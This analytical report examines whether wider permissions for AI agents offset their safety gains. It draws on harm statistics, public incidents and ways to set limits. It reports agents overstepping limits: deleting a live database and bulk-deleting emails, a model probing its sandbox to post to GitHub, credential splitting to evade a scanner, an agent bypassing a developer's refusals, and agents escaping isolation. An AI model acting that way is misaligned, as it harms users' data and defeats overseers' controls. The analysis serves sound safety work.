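The only published comparison of serious harm under different permission settings in real use comes from Anthropic. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage to production, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

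Both percentages are shares of the flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The percentages therefore can't show how often agents cause serious harm, or which mode caused more in total. The next table uses Anthropic's percentages with invented numbers of flagged sessions.

| | Flagged sessions | Share with serious unrequested harm | Sessions with such harm |
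| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual approval | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
| Auto mode, same number | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| Auto mode, 25% more | 1,250 | 2.4% | 30 |
| Auto mode, 2.6 times as many | 2,625 | 2.4% | 63 |
| Auto mode, four times as many | 4,000 | 2.4% | 96 |

So if switching to auto mode led to about 2.6 times as many flagged sessions, the increase would cancel the advantage. This break-even factor is much lower than the 7.8 from the tester study, but it measures something different. An auto-mode session may contain far more actions than a manual one, and the 2.4% already includes any harm from those extra actions. The gain could disappear if there were more sessions or if Anthropic flagged a larger share of them.

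The comparison also depends on what gets a session flagged, which Anthropic doesn't explain. If its systems flag sessions in which the agent tried something dangerous, auto mode's share would be low because the classifier had blocked many of those attempts, which is real protection. If they tend to flag sessions that are merely long or unusual, auto mode might supply many harmless ones, and its share would be low even if the classifier had stopped nothing.

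Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Users who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The bias could also run the other way if people picked auto mode for their largest and most ambitious tasks.

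The "manual" label is loose because many users have allow rules, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. The published comparison leaves out bypass mode, although many sessions start in it. Those sessions would best show what happens when an operator removes approvals without replacing them.

The result is good evidence that the average auto-mode user wasn't worse off than the average manual user, at least among flagged sessions. It comes from a single two-month period, so it can't show whether total harm rose or fell as people changed modes.

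### The share of actions that cannot be undone

Severe harm often starts with an action that nobody can reverse. For a study published in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 agent actions from its public API. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These actions could do lasting damage if they were wrong, but most were presumably what the user wanted, so the share that did damage must be much smaller.

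The estimate is rough because Claude judged each action separately, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer has backups or a person reviewing the work later. Some actions may have been simulated. Long coding jobs contribute many more actions to the sample than short jobs, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, so the share could be quite different in customer service or finance.

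Irreversible actions can be a small share of all actions and still occur in a large share of jobs. If they were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster, with an agent that answers customers taking dozens a day and one that tidies code taking almost none.

This share directly affects the mean loss, L. Suppose operators moved agents into more consequential work and the irreversible share doubled to 1.6%. Even if an agent did no extra work, it would have to make half as many mistakes to keep the number of irreversible errors the same. Repeating the study would show whether the share is rising, but Anthropic has published the figure only once. It expects agents to work more often at the extremes of risk and autonomy.

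Few agents were doing high-risk work with much independence in February 2026. Anthropic grouped similar actions and had Claude score each group for risk and for how independently the agent was working, and very few groups scored high on both. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. In 73%, a person seemed to be involved somehow, though Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Operators were apparently still holding back where mistakes would do the most harm. This is more reassuring about early 2026 than about later years, because Trammell's model predicts that operators who are holding back will loosen permissions most when agents improve.

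### Had anyone widened access because they trusted the agent?

Individual accidents can show whether risk compensation has ever led to harm, if someone explains why the agent had its access. Only one of four well-known cases is a clear example of such harm.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her real inbox. She had tested it for weeks on a "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She gave it the same instruction for the real inbox, which was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost. It began deleting emails in bulk. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the process.

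Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that, when asked on X whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a beginner's mistake, the director said it was a mistake. She "got overconfident" because the workflow had been working on a toy inbox for weeks. This closely fits risk compensation, since the agent's good behaviour led her to widen its access. But the agent had not become any more careful during those weeks, so the safety gain she relied on may never have existed. Willison's copy of her posts shows that the real inbox also caused a failure that the toy one was too small to reveal.

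A July 2025 case involving Replit's coding agent looks similar at first. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. According to Tom's Hardware, he was frustrated with it but still seemed positive on the eighth day. On the ninth, he found that it had deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

Lemkin had been trying to restrict the agent shortly before the accident. The product's design let the agent reach the production data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible. Replit promised to separate development and production databases. Lemkin's good opinion of the agent may explain why he was still using it, but there is no sign that he gave it access to the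 database because it had earned his trust.

The third case is disputed. In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that the engineer involved had broader permissions than usual. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and told CRN that AI was not the cause (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

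In both accounts, the agent or its user had too much access, but the reason is unclear from either. The engineers may have become less cautious because Kiro had worked well, or the permissions may have belonged to a senior employee and passed to whatever tool that person used. The second would be an ordinary access control mistake, and a more careful agent would have been given the same access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and gave to a limited number of staff under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results to GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but others had already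 seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

Staff had not widened the model's permissions, but the model got past its limits. Its runs had also become longer, which increases exposure. OpenAI gave it long runs because it could do long work. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle, so the new model was more capable but less likely to stay inside its limits. An operator who gave longer runs to a more capable model would have increased exposure while the failure rate was also rising. That is worse than risk compensation because there was no safety gain.

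Another incident shows how little permissions can restrict such a model. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its command for containing an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran. Each step might have looked acceptable to someone approving actions one at a time.

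The breakouts from AI companies' tests in 2026 are a separate category. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from an environment that was supposed to isolate them. The AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people also involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody in either case had decided that the agents were trustworthy enough to touch outside systems. Failures like these add to total severe harm and could become more common as companies run more agents, but tighter settings by ordinary operators would not have prevented them.

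We can't estimate how often trust leads to harm from one case in four, because these accidents became famous for being dramatic or embarrassing. We know Yue's motive only because a stranger asked her. Most operators who widen an agent's access after a good month never publicly explain why, whether or not it ends badly.

### Do people tighten permissions after an accident?

If operators have a fixed appetite for risk, as in risk homeostasis, they should tighten permissions after an accident and loosen them again once they feel safe. Ordinary caution would also explain the tightening, but it doesn't require the loosening to return risk to its old level, as homeostasis does.

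OpenAI's handling of its long-running model follows the first part of this pattern closely. After the incidents, it paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. It then restored limited access with deliberately conservative safeguards, which it later adjusted to interrupt people less.

Risk probably did not return to its old level, because the new monitor stayed in place. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is generous in places. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. There is no sign in OpenAI's account that it was willing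 to accept as much danger as before.

The company published this account on 20 July, saying it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The attack on Hugging Face took place the same month. It isn't clear whether the same model was involved, but OpenAI staff had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour in its most advanced agents weeks before the breakout, according to *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. Despite these signs, the company evidently didn't tighten everything in time.

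OpenAI tightened its controls much more after the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, stricter network limits and fewer standing privileges, meaning access that stays switched on when nobody is using it. OpenAI let work resume only after checking individual workloads, and a significant number stayed paused until it could move them to safer environments. It made restoration depend on the new protections rather than on time passing, which should leave each restored workload safer than it was.

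The accident was only one reason for the change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Because OpenAI was partly responding to an expected danger, the size of its reaction can't be attributed to the accident alone.

Anthropic was tightening some controls and loosening others. The August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default also described the classifier's new absolute ban on sending code or secrets outside. Whether these changes increase or reduce protection depends on the user, so they are not clear evidence that harm led to more caution.

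There is no sign that ordinary users in general began giving agents less freedom after public accidents. The longest Claude Code turns kept getting longer in the months after Replit's widely reported failure, and the share of users with an allow rule for shell commands was still growing in June 2026, four months after Yue's posts.

These figures would miss a short-lived reaction, and they still include old allow rules. The user population was also changing quickly, so many of the people granting wide permissions in June may never have heard of either accident. A much better test would be to count how many established users start sessions in bypass mode each week before and after a well-publicised accident. Anthropic should already have the data for this.

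Individuals sometimes react to incidents, as one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues did, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, those who knew of incidents reported looking less closely. Experiencing an incident is presumably more persuasive than reading about one. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw apologised and recorded a rule in its memory that it must show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. This was another written instruction, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites the accident to distinguish telling an agent to ask first from making it unable to act without permission.

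## Which limits keep the safety gain when permissions widen?

The limits that keep the safety gain are those the operator can't loosen when the agent starts to look trustworthy. Most limits on agents are settings that the operator can change in seconds, so they slow risk compensation without preventing it. A few are harder to loosen, because someone else controls them or because the agent lacks the means to do the damage.

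A more careful agent lowers p in the harm formula, N × p × m × L. The limits in this table hold down the number of actions (N), the share of harmful actions that no check stops (m) or the mean loss (L).

| Limit | Term it holds down | How an operator could undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow credentials, separate production access | L | Issue broader credentials |
| Spending cap over a period | N × L | Raise the cap |
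| Actions the agent may never take | m | Change the mode or rewrite the rule |
| Fallback to a person after repeated blocks | m | Run the agent with nobody there |
| Approval for irreversible actions | m | Approve without reading |
| Widening in stages | Growth of N, m and L | Skip a stage, or count an old model's runs |

### Limits on the loss

An agent can't delete a production database that it has no way to reach. L is zero for that harm, and it stays zero however much work the operator adds and however many checks she drops. A limit that only cuts L to a tenth of its previous value has a break-even factor of ten, so ten times as much work cancels the safety gain.

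In *The Missing Boundary*, no agent lost control in any of the 600 runs where no forbidden action was available. The design guaranteed this result, because the experiment counts only unauthorised actions that take effect. Making forbidden actions unavailable is still an appealing limit because it works whether or not the agent has good judgment.

A narrow credential lets the agent do only one job, such as reading billing records. It fails as a limit if the agent can get broader credentials. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Separate production access addresses this by keeping the powerful credentials off the machine where the agent works, which is roughly what Replit promised after its agent deleted a customer's database.

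A spending cap works best when it limits total spending over a period. An agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can still lose $20,000 by making 400 bad purchases. A cap of $2,000 a month applies regardless of N, p and m, but only to losses that pass through the capped account.

An operator has to decide to raise a cap or issue a broader credential, but approval can become a weaker check without any decision if she stops reading the prompts.

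### Actions an agent may never take

Claude Code's auto mode sorts its rules by how easily a user can override them. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a hard deny applies whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside. Soft denies block destructive actions, such as force pushes and production deployments, unless the user has written an exception or asks for that exact action. "Force-push this branch" is enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't.

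A user in a hurry is unlikely to get past a hard deny, but one who changes the settings can. Anthropic says that anyone who needs to send such data can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A user can also remove the ban by accident, because a personal list of hard denies replaces the built-in list unless it includes a marker that keeps the defaults. The ban also depends on which destinations count as outside. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft a list of trusted destinations, based partly on the commands it has recently run. This should reduce false alarms, but the user must accept or reject the whole draft and may trust more destinations than they meant to.

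If a firm's administrators write a limit as a deny rule in centrally managed settings, Claude Code blocks the action before the classifier sees it, and individual developers can't override the rule. A soft deny is weaker, because a developer can override it by adding an exception. According to Anthropic's permissions page, deny rules take precedence over all others, so a broad deny overrides a narrow permission.

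Rules of this kind match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push written another way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. If the agent's credential didn't allow it to push to the server, a push would fail however the agent wrote the command.

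Limits that exist only in the conversation are weaker still. Auto mode's classifier follows an instruction such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. *The Missing Boundary* tested the same weakness in simulation. The agent broke its limits in 87% of runs when the shortened history left them out, and in none when the history kept them.

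When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code also suspends rules that allow any shell command, any Python script or the launch of other agents, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the classifier. Anthropic's engineers admit that their list of such rules will always be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force, so a permitted test command could run with a destructive option without the classifier checking it, unless the user turns on a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier. The suspended rules return when the user leaves auto mode.

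People rarely choose absolute limits when they write their own rules for an agent. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules, but those rules stopped all 31 cases of overreach that they covered. Ten of the 16 concerned private information, the only category that the agent's tasks didn't require, so people may be willing to rule out an action mainly when they don't expect to need it.

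The rules worked perfectly because Ting Yan had assigned each action to a category by hand. In a separate test, a model sorted 120 real tools by what they could do, and a simulated "never" rule then let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Keeping a person for a few decisions

Auto mode falls back to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't adjust these thresholds. Only attempts that the classifier catches count towards them. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's tester study, and each miss is independent, an agent that keeps trying has about a 30% chance of getting one through in its first three attempts. The chance is probably lower when the agent repeats a command, because a classifier that has recognised a command once will usually recognise it again.

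The fallback also works only if a person is available. Anthropic's engineering post said that a scripted run with nobody at the keyboard would end at the threshold. According to the current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Over 20 attempts, at the same miss rate, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%. An operator who trusts the agent enough to leave it unattended can therefore lose this limit. Claude Code also has a stricter mode for unattended work, which refuses anything the user hasn't approved in advance. Recent versions start scripted runs in Manual mode unless the user chooses another, with much the same effect.

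Another approach is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated in February, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would ask for approval about eight times a day, few enough for the operator to read each request properly.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. This should help, but it may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Prompts may also become more frequent. If the agent's workload grows fivefold and the share of its actions that are irreversible rises to 4%, the operator will face 200 prompts a day and be tempted to remove the rule.

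*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tries to reduce permission prompts by predicting the user's answer. Its model matched people's decisions about sharing data 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was confident, so about one in 18 of its confident predictions was still wrong. A model trained on approvals that people gave because they were tired would also keep approving similar requests.

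### Widening in stages

Staged widening means giving an agent more access only after a stated number of clean runs. The operator then responds to a record instead of an impression. Because n clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3/n, an operator who could lose L in one failure, and who accepts an average loss of at most h per run, needs

n = 3L ÷ h

Here is an invented example for an operator who accepts $1 per run and does 50 runs a day.

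| What the next stage puts at risk | Loss from one failure | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the code | $100 | 300 | 6 days |
| A shared test system | $2,000 | 6,000 | 4 months |
| The production database | $50,000 | 150,000 | 8 years |
| The production database, with frequent backups | $5,000 | 15,000 | 10 months |

Limits on loss and limits on pace therefore work together, since the backups cut the waiting time tenfold.

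Runs count as evidence for widening an agent's permissions only if the agent could have failed in the ways the wider permissions would allow. The operator can collect this evidence by letting the agent propose production commands for a person to approve, and counting every proposal that should be refused as a failure. The results depend on how well that person recognizes which commands to refuse.

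The record also has to restart with each new model. At 50 runs a day, the operator in the table would complete 3,750 runs in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. That is enough to justify risking only $1,250, so the operator would never reach the shared test system. A vendor or a large firm could justify risking more by pooling runs from many users, if their work is similar enough.

Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages, but it scheduled the stages by date and gave no number of clean sessions that would trigger the next stage.

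Staged widening stops an operator from granting too much access, but it doesn't keep the safety gain by itself. If h stays at $1, a more careful agent passes more stages, and the operator keeps adding access until the possible loss is back near $1 a run. The fixed h acts as what Wilde calls a target level of risk. To keep some of the gain, the operator has to lower h as agents improve, or set a limit on access that stays in place however good an agent's record is.

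### Do safeguards invite more risk?

Every limit described here is also a safeguard, so it could lead people to take more risks. Developers already grant access more readily when an agent works in isolation. One respondent to the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted agents confined to chosen folders and tools so that the agents wouldn't need constant attention.

Bhatia and Neuman apply the objection to rollback, the automatic undoing of an agent's mistakes. An agent can estimate how well an action matches what the user wanted and, when its confidence is above a threshold, proceed without asking the user to confirm. If wrong guesses are very easy to undo, the developer can lower the threshold and let the agent guess more often. The developer gets a smoother product, while others pay for the computing and deal with the constant rollbacks. Bhatia and Neuman add that easy recovery for the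 reversible parts of a job changes how people and agents treat the irreversible parts.

In one example, an agent tries to rent an apartment. A rollback can release money the agent has only reserved, but it can't recover a holding deposit that the user has forfeited.

The danger depends on how much of the damage from wrong guesses a rollback undoes. If it undoes a share f, the user breaks even when the agent makes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as many wrong guesses. A rollback that undoes 90% of the damage leaves the user better off unless the agent makes at least ten times as many wrong guesses. For a forfeited deposit, f is zero, so any extra guessing means more harm. Easy rollback is therefore most dangerous when the same confidence threshold governs reversible and irreversible actions. Bhatia and Neuman's proposal would help here because it requires more confidence for actions that are harder to undo.

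Their proposed penalty to the agent's reputation score would be permanent and would apply even when a rollback works completely, much as aviation safety programmes record near-misses in which nobody was hurt. They also want the penalty to apply to whoever issued the agent's permission. Otherwise, a developer could escape it by releasing a new version. When a new version replaces the old model, a clean record should expire, but the developer's record of rollbacks should carry over. The penalty could backfire if it gave developers a reason to define fewer remedies.

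The best answer to the objection is a cap on permissions that the operator cannot lift. An operator who feels safer because the agent can't reach production may give it more work and stop watching it, but neither change lets the agent destroy the production database. Minor harm within the cap may well rise, but the severe harm it covers can't, as long as the cap blocks every route to that harm and someone other than the operator controls the cap.

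That second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. At Bashi AI, an agent lifted the rule that was supposed to restrain it. An administrator who can relax a central deny rule after a good quarter can undo the safety gain for the whole firm at once. The cap is safest when controlled by someone who gains little from loosening it, such as a security team that isn't responsible for delivery dates.

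### Figures that would show the net effect

To show whether operators have offset the safety gain by widening permissions, vendors and firms would have to publish how many of an agent's actions were irreversible, what share of those a person or model checked, and how much severe harm followed, both per run and in total.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1 million | 4 million |
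| Irreversible actions | 1 million | 8 million |
| Share of those checked | 90% | 60% |
| Severe accidents | 100 | 200 |
| Severe accidents per million runs | 100 | 50 |

The agents did twice as much severe harm in total, though a vendor that published only the last row could claim that they had become twice as safe. They became much more careful, but operators more than cancelled the improvement by letting them take 32 times as many unchecked irreversible actions (3.2 million, up from 100,000). If all the accidents came from those actions, the chance that one caused an accident fell by a factor of 16.

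Vendors would need to split these figures by model and permission mode, because the effects of changing the model and changing the settings can otherwise look the same. They already collect some of this data. Anthropic reports that auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May, but this figure counts attempts and doesn't measure harm.

Vendors can't usually see whether a customer restored a deleted table from a backup, so firms would have to report it. The rollback records that Bhatia and Neuman propose would contain this information, and 57.9% of respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues want persistent logs of what agents do. The same records could test the rollback argument. If rollbacks per run rose after recovery became easier, with the same model doing similar work, developers probably became less careful.
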